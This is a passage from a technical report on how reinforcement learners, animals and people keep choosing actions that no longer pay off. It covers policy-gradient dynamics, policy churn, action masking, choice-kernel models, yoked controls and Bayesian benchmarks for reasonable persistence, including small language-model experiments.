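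Suppose there are two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives no reward, and the learning rate is 0.4. Halving the useless action's probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes about 130 updates. Halving it from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent takes about 1,250. If the agent makes one choice per update, it tries the useless action only about once on average during each halving. Mei and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward the agent is missing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

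A failed attempt at a rare action still has a full-sized effect, except in methods that compare attempts within a group and learn nothing when the whole group fails. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that an importance correction, which could make up for the rarity by enlarging the update after each attempt, cancels out in softmax policy gradient. It doesn't cancel out in neural replicator dynamics, a closely related method, but the updates become noisier. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) reports that softmax policy gradient has major problems adapting even in the simplest tasks that change over time, and removing an action is one such change.

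A correct mask keeps the gradient for the removed action's logit at zero, but a small programming mistake can make it nonzero. In Huang and Ontañón's example, an agent with four equal logits takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. If the third action is masked correctly, the logits change in the proportions 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. In what they call naive masking, the program uses the mask to choose actions but not to calculate the gradient. The changes are then 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the masked logit falls although the agent never tried the action. With a reward of −1, it would rise. On two of the four game maps they tested, agents with naive masking scored the same 40 points as agents with correct masking, so a tester might not notice the mistake from the scores.

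An agent can also get stuck on a new action after its previously preferred action stops being rewarded. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) considers three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so the expected push on the best action is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085. The push on the second-best action is 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038, more than four times as large. The second-best action becomes more likely, and the agent needs over 7,000 updates to escape from the suboptimal policy. Swapping the first two starting probabilities made the agent converge quickly.

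In a removal test, the action with a probability of 0.94 could be a disabled lever that now gives almost no reward, and the one with 0.05 could be its look-alike. Even if the look-alike had its small head start only because it resembles the lever, it might dominate the agent's behaviour for thousands of updates. It would have to give a reasonably good reward to do so, because a completely useless action would not beat the average for long.

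*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the same problem a "gravity well" and notes that the probability of the best action can even decrease. But faster learning isn't always safer. According to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), if an algorithm reacts too strongly to the actions it happens to sample, a long enough run of one poor action can stop the agent from ever trying the others again.

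Many programs add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Mei and colleagues prove that this makes convergence much faster, but to a policy that is still partly random. For the agent with the lever, a bonus equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 would remove the panel tap's lead over the idle actions, leaving the tap and each idle action with a lasting probability of about 0.10.

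Mei and Osband propose a different remedy, which weights each update according to the action's advantage and how unlikely the action was. Their agent escapes much faster in the example with three actions, but it learns very little from rare failures. If an action has a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −0.99, the weight is only about 0.01 at the setting in their illustration. Eighteen failed tries would therefore affect this agent quite differently from one that uses ordinary Q-learning.

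### How networks change the values of untried actions

In a neural network, the same weights help to calculate the values of many actions, so a value can change even if the agent never takes the action. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for how an update on one state and action, (s, a), affects another pair, (s̄, ā):

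change in Q(s̄, ā) ≈ α × k × δ

Here δ is the error that the update corrects, and k measures how much the two values depend on the same weights. For the linear agent described earlier, k is the overlap between the two lists of features. If k is zero, the value of the untried action stays the same, as it does in a table.

These side effects can be surprisingly large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied deep Q-learning agents that play Atari games. After a single update, the action with the highest value changed in about 10 percent of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. In the game Pong, the rate was still about 5 percent per update after the agent had stopped improving, which means that much of this churn doesn't reflect better play.

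Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It stayed high when they trained on a fixed set of data and when they used fixed learning targets. It dropped sharply when they froze every layer of the network except the top one, which suggests that deep learning is largely responsible. Churn was also lower with a method that widens the gap between the best and second-best action values.

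A removed action's value or logit can drift during continued training, so a single reading of an analogue may be unusually high or low. Frozen copies avoid further drift, but a copy saved one update earlier might have ranked the actions differently. Averaging over several copies saved at nearby updates would help. Churn may also speed up unlearning, because an action that briefly has the highest value gets tried. Schaul and colleagues found that agents with ε set to zero could still explore well enough to do well in many games.

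Tang and Berseth add that churn can build up, because a change in the values alters the policy, which then affects the next update to the values. They reduce churn by penalising changes in the network's output on a separate batch of data. This method would probably also slow the drift of a removed action's value, so the test group and its controls should use the same settings.

### Valid-action suppression

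Sometimes the side effects all push in the same direction. Zabounidis and colleagues study actions that are useful in only a few places, such as descending, which is possible only on a staircase. An agent trained without a mask tries to descend in corridors, fails, and learns to try less often. Because the network represents staircases and corridors similarly, the probability of descending also drops on staircases, before the agent has ever reached one.

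For a simplified network with fixed features, they prove an upper limit on the action's probability at a state s* that the agent hasn't visited yet:

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K is the total suppression so far, which grows with every update that suppresses the action in a similar state. The result holds only if a better action is available in every visited state and the features of s* overlap with those of the visited states.

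In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase started at about 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered only once the agent was reaching staircases often. Agents that trained with a mask chose to descend at staircases with a probability of roughly 0.5 to 1. (They did very badly when the researchers lifted the mask.)

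This is roughly the opposite of superstition, since the agent avoids an action that works. But the same mechanism can distort a removal test. If a tester disables the panel in one room, the agent may also stop tapping panels that still work in other rooms. In that case, a low probability on the analogue doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about the analogue itself. Masking the panel instead of disabling it prevents this.

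An entropy bonus only partly solves the problem. In a later version of the paper, Zabounidis and colleagues call it "reactive rather than preventive", because the bonus has no direct effect in a state until the agent visits that state.

### Self-confirming superposition traps

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which repeatedly trying an action doesn't teach an agent what the action is worth, even when the agent's updates credit the right action and ignore masked ones. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting some of them overlap. This works well when the overlapping features rarely occur together, but causes errors when they do.

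Their simplest agent has to store three features in two dimensions. It chooses between two branches, S and E, and then has to report the values of two features. These are features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3 on branch S, and features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2 on branch E. The base reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E, and the agent loses reward for every error.

If the agent always chooses S, it never needs features 1 and 2 together, so it can store them in the same direction without losing any reward. It then gets a reward of 0 on S. On E, it confuses the two features half the time, which lowers its average reward by 1, to −0.5. The agent is right that E gives less reward with this arrangement. But if it chose E and rearranged its features to suit, it would get 0.5.

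Choosing E occasionally doesn't help, because the arrangement that suits S remains the best fit to the agent's data as long as E makes up less than about 38 percent of its choices. An agent that had to choose E a third of the time would keep finding that E gives less reward, however long it trained. Rarely chosen actions have little weight when the network is fitted to the data, so the best fit can include a large error on them.

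Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks trained with PPO, a common policy gradient method. With a small representation, only 4 of 100 agents that initially preferred S ended up favouring E. All 100 agents that initially preferred E continued to do so, and they earned more reward. With a much larger representation, every agent ended up favouring E, whatever its initial preference.

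A trapped agent isn't superstitious, because S really does yield more reward for it as things stand. In a removal test, however, the agent could appear to cling to an analogue when the real problem is that its network represents the alternative badly. Counting tries wouldn't reveal this, so a tester could instead give the alternative a larger share of the training data. In the simplest example, E already yields more reward than S once the agent has fitted its features to equal amounts of data from both branches. The researchers also prove that replaying enough stored experience of the better action can restore its advantage, provided the fitting errors are small enough.

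It is unclear how common such traps are in practice. The proofs cover simplified models. Related interventions also improved performance in some standard tasks, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these gains don't show that superposition was the cause.

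## Telling exploration apart from durable spurious learning

An agent that chooses a useless action after a removal may be exploring, repeating past choices or acting on a value it learned from accidental rewards. Choice counts often can't distinguish between these explanations, and the counts can change greatly even when the agent has learned nothing.

### What happens when the lever goes

The agent with the lever and the panel values the useless tap at 0.3 and the two idle actions at 0. Under epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, it chooses each of these three actions 2.5 percent of the time, so its choice rates don't show that it overvalues the tap.

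If the tester removes the lever, the tap has the highest value of the three remaining actions. Its probability becomes 1 − 0.1 + 0.1/3, or 93.3 percent. The softmax agent, with a temperature of 0.5, changes much less:

| | Epsilon-greedy, with lever | Epsilon-greedy, without | Softmax, with lever | Softmax, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 92.5% | – | 66% | – |
| Panel tap | 2.5% | 93.3% | 16% | 48% |
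| Each idle action | 2.5% | 3.3% | 9% | 26% |
| Tap divided by idle | 1 | 28 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

Neither agent learned anything between the two measurements. The epsilon-greedy agent's jump reveals a wrong value that was hidden while the lever was available, but it doesn't show how large that value is. If the agent valued the tap at 0.001 instead of 0.3, the tap's probability would still rise to 93.3 percent.

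For the softmax agent, the ratio of taps to idle actions stays at 1.82, and the tester can turn it back into a difference in value:

Q(tap) − Q(idle) = τ ln[ π(tap) / π(idle) ] = 0.5 × ln 1.82 = 0.3

This only works if the tester knows the temperature. With the lever gone, the same difference of 0.3 would give the tap a probability of 40 percent at a temperature of 1 and 91 percent at 0.1. A high policy mass after a removal is therefore not evidence of new learning. The tester should report the mass with the values, the ratio before and after the removal, and ε or τ.

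Two testers could also get different results from the same frozen agent if their programs apply the mask at different points. If a program calculates all four epsilon-greedy probabilities, then deletes the lever's and scales up the rest, each remaining action gets one third, because each started at 2.5 percent. If it deletes the lever before looking for the best action, the tap gets 93.3 percent.

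### Exploration floors and greedy choices

The exploration floor is the minimum probability that an agent gives to an action, however low its estimated value. Under epsilon-greedy the floor is ε/|A|, so with ε = 0.1 it rises from 2.5 to 3.3 percent when the tester removes one of four actions. A tester who kept using the old floor would see the agent choose idle actions a third more often than expected and might look for another cause. Softmax has no fixed floor, and the best substitute is the probability of a matched control action.

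A tester can eliminate exploratory taps by setting ε to zero in a frozen copy of the agent, so that it always takes the action it values most. Any remaining taps reflect how the agent ranks the actions. However, greedy evaluation exaggerates small differences, since the agent always chooses the tap whether its value leads by 0.3 or by 0.001. It can also hide a real difference. When the lever is present, the greedy agent never taps, even though the value it learned for the tap is still wrong.

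Small differences are a particular problem in neural networks, which rarely give two actions exactly the same value. Among three useless actions, one will usually have a slightly higher value by chance, and an epsilon-greedy agent will choose it 93.3 percent of the time. That action would be the tap in about a third of agents, even if training had never favoured it.

Experimenters can't turn off exploration in animals and people by setting ε to zero, so they rely more on a matched control action. The control also helps because removing rewards can itself change behaviour. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* cites many studies in which behaviour became more variable at first when rewards stopped. A rat that has lost its working lever may try everything in the cage, including a lever that looks like the old one. If it presses a different-looking lever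 just as often, the resemblance probably isn't why it presses the similar one.

### Preferences that only seem to last

Continued training should separate exploration from learned value, because a fixed exploration floor stays where it is while a wrong value shrinks with each failure. Suppose the lever is gone, nothing gives a reward, and the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error after each tap:

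| Unrewarded taps | Value of the tap | Softmax probability | Epsilon-greedy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 48% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 38% | 93.3% |
| 18 | 0.045 | 35% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.000008 | 33% | 93.3% |

The softmax probability falls towards one third, as it should. The epsilon-greedy probability doesn't change at all, because the idle actions are worth exactly 0 to the agent and even 0.000008 is more than that. A tester who counted only choices would report a superstition at full strength after a hundred failures, when almost nothing is left of it. (In a neural network, small random changes in the values would probably end the tie-break much sooner.)

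One remedy is to give the agent a slightly better alternative. If the agent had already learned that one idle action gave a reward of 0.05, it would switch to that action after the eighteenth unrewarded tap. The number of taps before the switch would then measure the tap's starting value.

A preference can also last because the agent rarely tests it. For example, policy gradient methods are slow to unlearn actions they rarely take. A learner that has seen only a few failures may also be right to keep trying, and a tester can judge whether it is right only by comparing it with an ideal Bayesian learner given the same evidence.

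### Value or mere repetition

People and animals tend to repeat what they have just done, whether or not it worked. Someone who practised tapping a panel may go on tapping it without expecting anything from it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe a standard way to represent this tendency. The model keeps a second number for each action, the choice kernel, which tracks how often the learner has chosen that action recently:

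CK(a) ← CK(a) + α_c [ chosen(a) − CK(a) ]

Here chosen(a) is 1 if the learner has just taken action a and 0 otherwise, and α_c controls how quickly old choices fade. Rewards don't appear in the formula. The fullest of their models adds the kernel to the action value inside a softmax rule:

π(a) = exp( βQ(a) + β_c CK(a) ) / Σ exp( βQ(b) + β_c CK(b) )

The weights β and β_c determine how strongly value and repetition influence the choice, and β is 1/τ. Suppose both weights are 2 and the lever is gone. A learner that values the tap at 0.3 and has no tendency to repeat its actions will tap 48 percent of the time, and so will a learner that gives the tap zero value but has a choice kernel of 0.3 for it.

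With learning rates of 0.1, a single unrewarded tap lowers the first learner's value to 0.27 and its probability of tapping again to 46 percent. The same tap raises the second learner's kernel to 0.37 and its probability of tapping again to 51 percent. One choice by one person couldn't reveal so small a difference, but a few hundred choices might. Devaluing the reward, for instance by letting an animal eat its fill first, can also help distinguish value from habit.

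Repetition also matters when fitting models to real behavior. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* models mice that must press a lever more times for each successive reward, with an inactive lever beside it. The best-fitting of its four models included a tendency to repeat past choices. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, adding choice history also improved the fit of both models of human choices.

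Leaving repetition out of the model can produce false findings. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with known behaviour. Some tended to repeat choices but learned equally from good and bad results. Fitting a model without a repetition term made them appear to learn more from good results. Other learners did learn more from good results and had no tendency to repeat, but fitting a model that assumed equal learning rates made them appear to have one. A hybrid model with both a repetition term and separate learning rates identified the true behaviour in both cases.

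The distinction matters in a removal test because someone who learns little from failure keeps a wrong value longer. If the learner corrects a twentieth of the error after each failure instead of a tenth, a value of 0.3 takes 35 unrewarded tries instead of 18 to fall below 0.05. A tester who ignored repetition might wrongly conclude that a person still held a false belief about the panel.

Sugawara and Katahira then tested 143 people in each of two versions of a choice task. When the model had no repetition term, participants seemed to give more weight to results that supported their choices. This difference disappeared with a term that covered several past choices, but not with one that covered only the most recent choice. The researchers also reanalysed two datasets from published reports of unequal learning and confirmed the finding in one but not the other.

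Collins (2025) goes further in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* and questions whether people in some common learning tasks track value at all. Her reanalysis covers seven datasets and 594 people. In most of the datasets, participants had to learn which of three actions was correct for each of several images. A person who makes a mistake has two wrong actions to choose from, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the one that has failed more often.

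With two or three images to remember, participants did this. With six images, in four of the five datasets that tested six, they were about as likely to repeat their more frequent mistake as to make the other one. In two datasets, their mistakes late in learning were ones they had already made more often.

The best explanation Collins found combines working memory, which is fast and accurate but limited, with a slow process that strengthens an action each time the person takes it, whether the feedback is "correct" or "incorrect". The slow process alone would perform at chance, but working memory produces enough correct choices for the combination to look like ordinary value learning. A seventh dataset, with random rewards and 34 participants, gave a similar result. The tasks were designed to isolate working memory, so the result may not extend to all reward learning. Still, it describes people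 who are not superstitious in this report's sense but keep repeating actions that have never been rewarded.

Such model fits are most useful when the subject is a person, an animal or a program that the tester can't inspect, but Wilson and Collins warn that modelling is rarely informative if simpler analyses show no effect. A simple first analysis would test whether an unrewarded tap makes the next tap more or less likely. Wilson and Collins also recommend simulating the competing models before the experiment to check that the design can distinguish them.

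### How many decisions, and how many agents

Suppose a tester can see only choices and wants to know whether an agent taps more often than its exploration floor of 2.5 percent. If the true rate is 4 percent, the number of decisions needed is:

n = [ ( 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is 0.025 and p₁ is 0.04. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The two terms in the numerator are 0.306 and 0.165, so n is (0.471 / 0.015)², or about 985 independent decisions. The tester would expect about 39 taps at the higher rate and 25 at the lower one. If the tester has to estimate the floor from a control action in a separate group, each group needs about 2,200 decisions.

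Reading the exact probabilities from a frozen agent avoids all this, because there is no sampling error. But an exact reading, like a thousand decisions by one agent, can show only that this agent prefers the tap, not that the training produces the preference. A different random seed might have led to a different result, so for a claim about training, each independently trained agent counts as one observation.

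Pooling decisions from several agents doesn't solve the problem. With m decisions per agent and a correlation of ρ between decisions by the same agent, the effective number of decisions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ten agents make 100 decisions each and ρ is a modest 0.05, the 1,000 decisions are equivalent to only about 170 independent ones.

The number of agents also limits how strong the evidence can be. With the three useless actions, luck alone would make the tap the favourite in about a third of agents. In a group of ten, at least seven would have to favour it before chance became an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 2 percent). If the tester compares matched pairs of agents, a common method is the sign-flip test, which checks how unusual the average difference would be if each pair's difference were equally likely to go either way. The smallest two-sided p-value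 it can give, when all n pairs differ in the same direction, is 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.06 for five pairs and 0.03 for six.

*ReplayLens* (2026) audits whether agents use the outcomes of their own choices. In 48 independent task streams, agents choose among four options and see only the result of their choice. The seven conditions include one without updates and one with shuffled outcomes. Only the comparison between the full method and the version without updates is confirmatory, which reduces the risk of picking out a lucky result afterwards. A superstition test could use both the no-update and shuffled-outcome controls. An agent that can't update shows what preferences it started with, and shuffling outcomes breaks the link between choices and results.

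Differences between seeds are informative in themselves. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how similarly agents act when they share a training method and differ only in accidents such as the random seed. They trained agents with eight algorithms on three Atari games. They then changed the games in dozens of ways, for example by removing a shelter or an enemy in *Space Invaders*, and compared the actions of ten agents per algorithm in 30 game states. Their measure is:

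R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N

N is the number of agents, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the agents have the same action probabilities and grows as they differ. If ten agents all tap, R is 1. If five tap and five idle in the same way, R is 0.70. With only three actions available, R for ten agents can't fall much below 0.53 however much they disagree, so a tester needs to know the lowest possible R before calling any score high.

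Exploration can also make R lower. Avery and colleagues sample one action from each agent, calculate R and average it over 30 repeats. If ten identical softmax agents each tapped with 48 percent probability, their sampled actions would often differ, and R would average only about 0.6. Using the exact probabilities would give the correct value of 1.

The best agents typically behaved less alike than the middling ones, although in *Space Invaders* agents trained with one algorithm, Rainbow, scored relatively well and behaved fairly consistently. Some algorithms produced very similar agents early in training, but only because these agents kept repeating the same default action. As the agents improved, they became less alike, and later they slowly became more alike again.

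Seeds can agree because of a default unrelated to reward. Disagreement is closer to what Skinner's account predicts, since his birds developed different rituals under the same feeding schedule. But random starting values could also make agents disagree, so each agent's final favourite needs checking against the actions that happened to precede its rewards. If an experiment deliberately places taps before rewards, however, most seeds in the test group should favour the tap.

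### Yoked learners and Church's objection

A control action shows whether a learner favours one useless action over another, while a yoked control shows what the same rewards do to a learner that can't influence them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes the classic example. Seligman and Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could stop a shock by pushing a panel with its head. The other, yoked dog got the same number of shocks, of the same length, but its panel had no effect. When the researchers later put the dogs in a box where jumping a barrier ended the shock, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape.

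In a superstition test, the yoked learner may also form accidental preferences, because its rewards arrive whatever it does, as they did for Skinner's pigeons. If a learner with control and its yoked partner both favour the same useless action, subtracting one preference from the other could hide both superstitions. The protocol described earlier reduces this risk because the tester decides when the taps happen in both groups.

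Russell Church raised a more basic objection in 1964. The rewards in a yoked pair fit the behaviour of the learner that produces them, so differences between individuals don't cancel out. An invented example shows how. Every animal presses a lever ten times of its own accord, and each press by the animal in control has a one in five chance of producing food. Half the animals are excitable and press four more times after each piece of food, while the others are calm and don't react. None of them learns that pressing produces food. The average number of presses is:

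| Animal in control | Yoked partner | Presses by animal in control | Presses by partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | Excitable | 50 | 50 |
| Excitable | Calm | 50 | 10 |
| Calm | Excitable | 10 | 18 |
| Calm | Calm | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 30 | 22 |

When an excitable animal controls the food, its extra presses bring more food, which makes it press even more. An excitable partner can't start this cycle because it doesn't control the food. The animals in control therefore press eight times more on average, which can be mistaken for learning about the lever. Testing more pairs would measure this difference more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

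One response is to use each animal as its own control. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, gave eight mice two levers in alternating five-minute periods. Both levers earned food, but every eighth press on the first also produced a mild shock. The researchers replayed these shocks with the same timing while the mouse had the second lever, regardless of what it did. The mice pressed the first lever less and showed no reduced preference for the second, so they were responding to what their presses caused and not just to the shocks.

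This removes differences between individuals, but a mouse can still change from one period to the next. The period in which the lever had real control also had to come first, because the replay used a recording of it. The experiment used punishment, so a superstition test would need to use the same design with rewards.

Another precaution is to check that the learners are equally responsive when the test begins. *Metaplasticity and behavior*, a paper on learning in the spinal cord, describes rats that had received controllable leg shocks, yoked shocks or none. Before testing them all with controllable shocks, the experimenters adjusted the intensity until all the rats flexed their legs equally strongly. The rats with earlier control then learned faster than the unshocked rats, and the yoked rats failed to learn. Such matching rules out unequal responsiveness at the start as the explanation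 for a difference at test, but it can't undo a bias that arose during training.

*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* accepts yoking as a control for irregular or delayed rewards, but not for the extra variability that comes from extinction. A yoked pigeon can repeat one response and still be rewarded, so no particular response consistently goes without reward. A learner whose actions control its rewards may have had many responses consistently go unrewarded. If the two explore differently after an action is removed, this difference in experience could be the cause.

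### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz applied the yoked design to two copies of a language model. The copies start with identical weights, which removes the differences between individuals that cause the bias in the example above. Schulz argues that their random choices favour neither copy systematically. This seems less certain once the copies have diverged, because the rewards still depend on what the copy in control does at the time. His second experiment avoids the problem by fixing the answers and rewards in advance.

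In the first experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, played a text game with two turns and answered A or B at each turn. Schulz had trained the starting model to answer B on the first turn and A on the second. In each pair, the copy with control received a reward with probability 0.9 after that sequence and 0.1 after any other. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both received a penalty of 0.2 whenever they answered B on the first turn, to stand in for the effort of pressing the panel.

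Eight pairs each played 512 games per copy, which makes 4,096 for each group:

| Answers | Copies with control | Yoked copies |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A (the trained sequence) | 4,039 | 634 |
| A, then A | 23 | 2,369 |
| Either of the other two sequences | 34 | 1,093 |

The yoked copies kept the earlier trained answer in only 15 percent of their games. This isn't good evidence against superstition, because the penalty gave them a real reason to abandon that answer. A higher figure wouldn't have been good evidence for superstition either, because the copies learned the preference from direct training on the answer, not from accidental rewards. The figure also includes the early games, when the copies had barely begun to change.

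The yoked copies answered A and then A at least twice as often as A and then B, though both sequences avoided the cost equally well and brought the same rewards. Perhaps they changed the answer that cost them something and kept the second half of the old sequence. But Schulz didn't set out to test this, and the experiment has no control that would rule out other explanations.

His main measure was how quickly the copies learned a new task afterwards, not superstition. He kept only the weights, trained each copy on a similar game with new answer tokens, and computed the exact probability of each sequence after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates. On a scale where 100 points equals a reward of 1, the copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than their yoked partners across these measurements. The difference was positive in all eight pairs (sign-flip p = 0.0078, the lowest value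 possible with eight pairs). The average difference was 3.02 points across eight further starting models, and 3.90 points with a model about three times the size, though that test used only four starting models.

The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than reference copies, which made the updates that all copies shared but learned nothing from rewards. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These comparisons suggest that the advantage arose because having control helped, and that lacking it did little harm. Another group practised the answers of the copies with control, without their rewards, and gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, so much of the benefit could have come from practising consistent answers.

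The second experiment removed that difference. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same prewritten answers and received two rewards in every batch of eight games. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's went to games picked without regard to the answers. No answer carried a penalty. The first copy later learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, and its probability of giving the correct sequence was 8.67 percentage points higher on average.

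These results complicate the use of yoked learners in a removal test. If past control changes how quickly a model learns, a preference may fade more slowly in one group because that group learns everything more slowly. A tester could check this by training spare copies from both groups on an unrelated task. The evidence is limited to small models and simple games, and Schulz considers it an open question whether animals given control also gain an advantage over untrained animals. The rats in *Metaplasticity and behavior* seem to have gained one, although their yoked partners, unlike the yoked model copies, did clearly worse than untrained rats.

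### Which explanation fits which results

In the table, "analogue" also covers a suspect action that stays available, such as the tap when the tester removes the lever.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The analogue and the control have equal values, and the agent chooses both at the exploration floor | Exploratory residue | Little, if the test is sensitive enough |
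| The agent chooses both equally often but values the analogue more | A wrong or outdated value that the choice rule hides | Superstition or obsolete learning: only the training conditions can decide |
| The analogue's probability jumps at removal, but the values don't change | The choice rule has redistributed probability | Whether the value was wrong before the removal |
| The analogue and the control both rise sharply after rewards stop | General exploration or greater variability | Whether a small preference is hidden in the rise |
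| The analogue keeps most of the choices, but its lead in value is close to zero | A near-tie under an epsilon-greedy or greedy rule | Little, if the tester can read the values |
| Each unrewarded try makes another try more likely | Repetition without regard to reward | Value and repetition may both contribute |
| The preference lasts for many decisions but few tries | Too little contrary experience | Whether it would survive more tries |
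| The preference fades slowly, and the agent is also slow on unrelated tasks | Slow learning in general | Whether the preference was unusually strong as well |
| Different seeds favour different useless actions | Accidental rewards or random starting values | Which of the two, unless the training logs link each favourite to earlier rewards |
| All seeds favour the same useless action | A shared default, or a regular coincidence in the training environment | Which of the two, unless the tester varies the timing of the rewards |
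| The analogue beats its control in the test group by more than in the yoked group, across seeds, and still does after 1,000 unrewarded tries | Persistent superstition | Whether it would survive still more experience |

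## When persistence is a reasonable inference

A learner that keeps trying an action after it stops working may be acting sensibly. Keys jam and web pages load slowly, so a learner that abandoned every action after one failure would do badly. In simple tasks, a tester can calculate how long a sensible learner would keep trying.

### How much a failure should count

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do the calculation for their text puzzles, in which a failed key may simply have jammed, or the lock may have changed so that only the hammer works. If a share ν of locks have changed, an ideal player starts with a belief of ν that this one has, and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. After k failures the belief is:

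π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

The key always fails if the lock has changed and fails with probability 0.2 if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five. With ν at 0.05, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 19, 25 to 19 and 125 to 19 over three failures. The probability of a change therefore rises from 5 percent to 21, 57 and 87 percent.

If the player has one try left and π is the probability that the lock has changed, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so the ideal player switches to it after the key fails twice. If 30 percent of locks had changed, a single failure would raise π to 0.68, and the player should switch immediately.

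Persistence is more reasonable when the action was unreliable. If the key had always worked, one failure would prove that the lock had changed. If it had worked only one time in five, a player who started with the same 5 percent belief that the lock had changed would need 14 failures, instead of the two in the earlier example, before a change became more likely than not.

The same reasoning covers analogues. Suppose a panel that paid on 80 percent of taps disappears, and the agent thinks a similar panel has an even chance of working just as well and is otherwise useless. A tap on it is worth 0.4 on average. An unfamiliar action with a one in twenty chance of working as well is worth 0.04, so choosing the look-alike first is sensible generalisation. After one unrewarded tap, the chance that the look-alike works drops to 17 percent, and after two it drops to 4 percent, which makes the unfamiliar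 action slightly better. (Feature overlap can produce the same first choice in a program, whether or not the resemblance means anything.)

A failure should count against what a learner has learned only if the learner can observe it. Waldmann, Schmid and colleagues (2012), in *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence*, taught rats that a light signalled sucrose and then presented the light without sucrose. For some rats, a metal plate blocked the drinking receptacle during this second phase, so they couldn't check whether the sucrose had come. When tested later, these rats expected sucrose more than rats that had been able to check. The plate also changed the look of the chamber, which may explain part of the difference, because an extinguished response often returns in a new setting. An action mask similarly prevents an agent from observing that the masked action would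 fail.

### Small models with a known prior

It is hard to say whether an ordinary language model persists too long, because nobody knows what its training implied about how often keys fail or locks change. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by writing all the training data themselves. They trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million games. The games had 39 rules, each pairing an obstacle with the tool that normally removes it. They tested nine of these rules.

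A scripted player produced the games. It always tried the usual tool first, and after k failures it switched with probability π(k). After two failures it switched only 57 percent of the time, although switching was always the better bet at that point.

The researchers compared π(k) with each model's switch probability, s(k), the share measure s described earlier, taken after k failures. Before any reinforcement learning, the models' switch probabilities were on average within two percentage points of the ideal belief for rules they had seen often. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, the switch probability moved less with each failure.

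The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. An attempt earned 1 if the model left the room within four to seven moves. Since the key usually works, most of the rewarded attempts used it, and one might expect the training to make the models more stubborn. This is what happened instead:

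| Situation | Ideal belief in a change | Switch probability before | Switch probability after | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

The models became more decisive in both directions. On new problems, training closed 74 to 95 percent of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible policy.

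After this training, the switch probability no longer shows what a model has inferred about the lock. A switch probability of 10 percent after one failure is further from the ideal belief than the earlier 22 percent, but closer to the ideal decision, which is never to switch at that point. The researchers therefore report the distance from the ideal belief and the ideal decision separately. Measured against the ideal decision, some unreasonable persistence remained, since the models still gave the key a 23 percent probability after two failures.

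### When the right switch is rare

In another set of games, the researchers mixed in a second scripted player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late to win under the step limit. By changing the mix, they varied how often the training games showed a switch after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. Seven levels of rarity, ten models at each level and three group sizes made 210 reinforcement learning runs.

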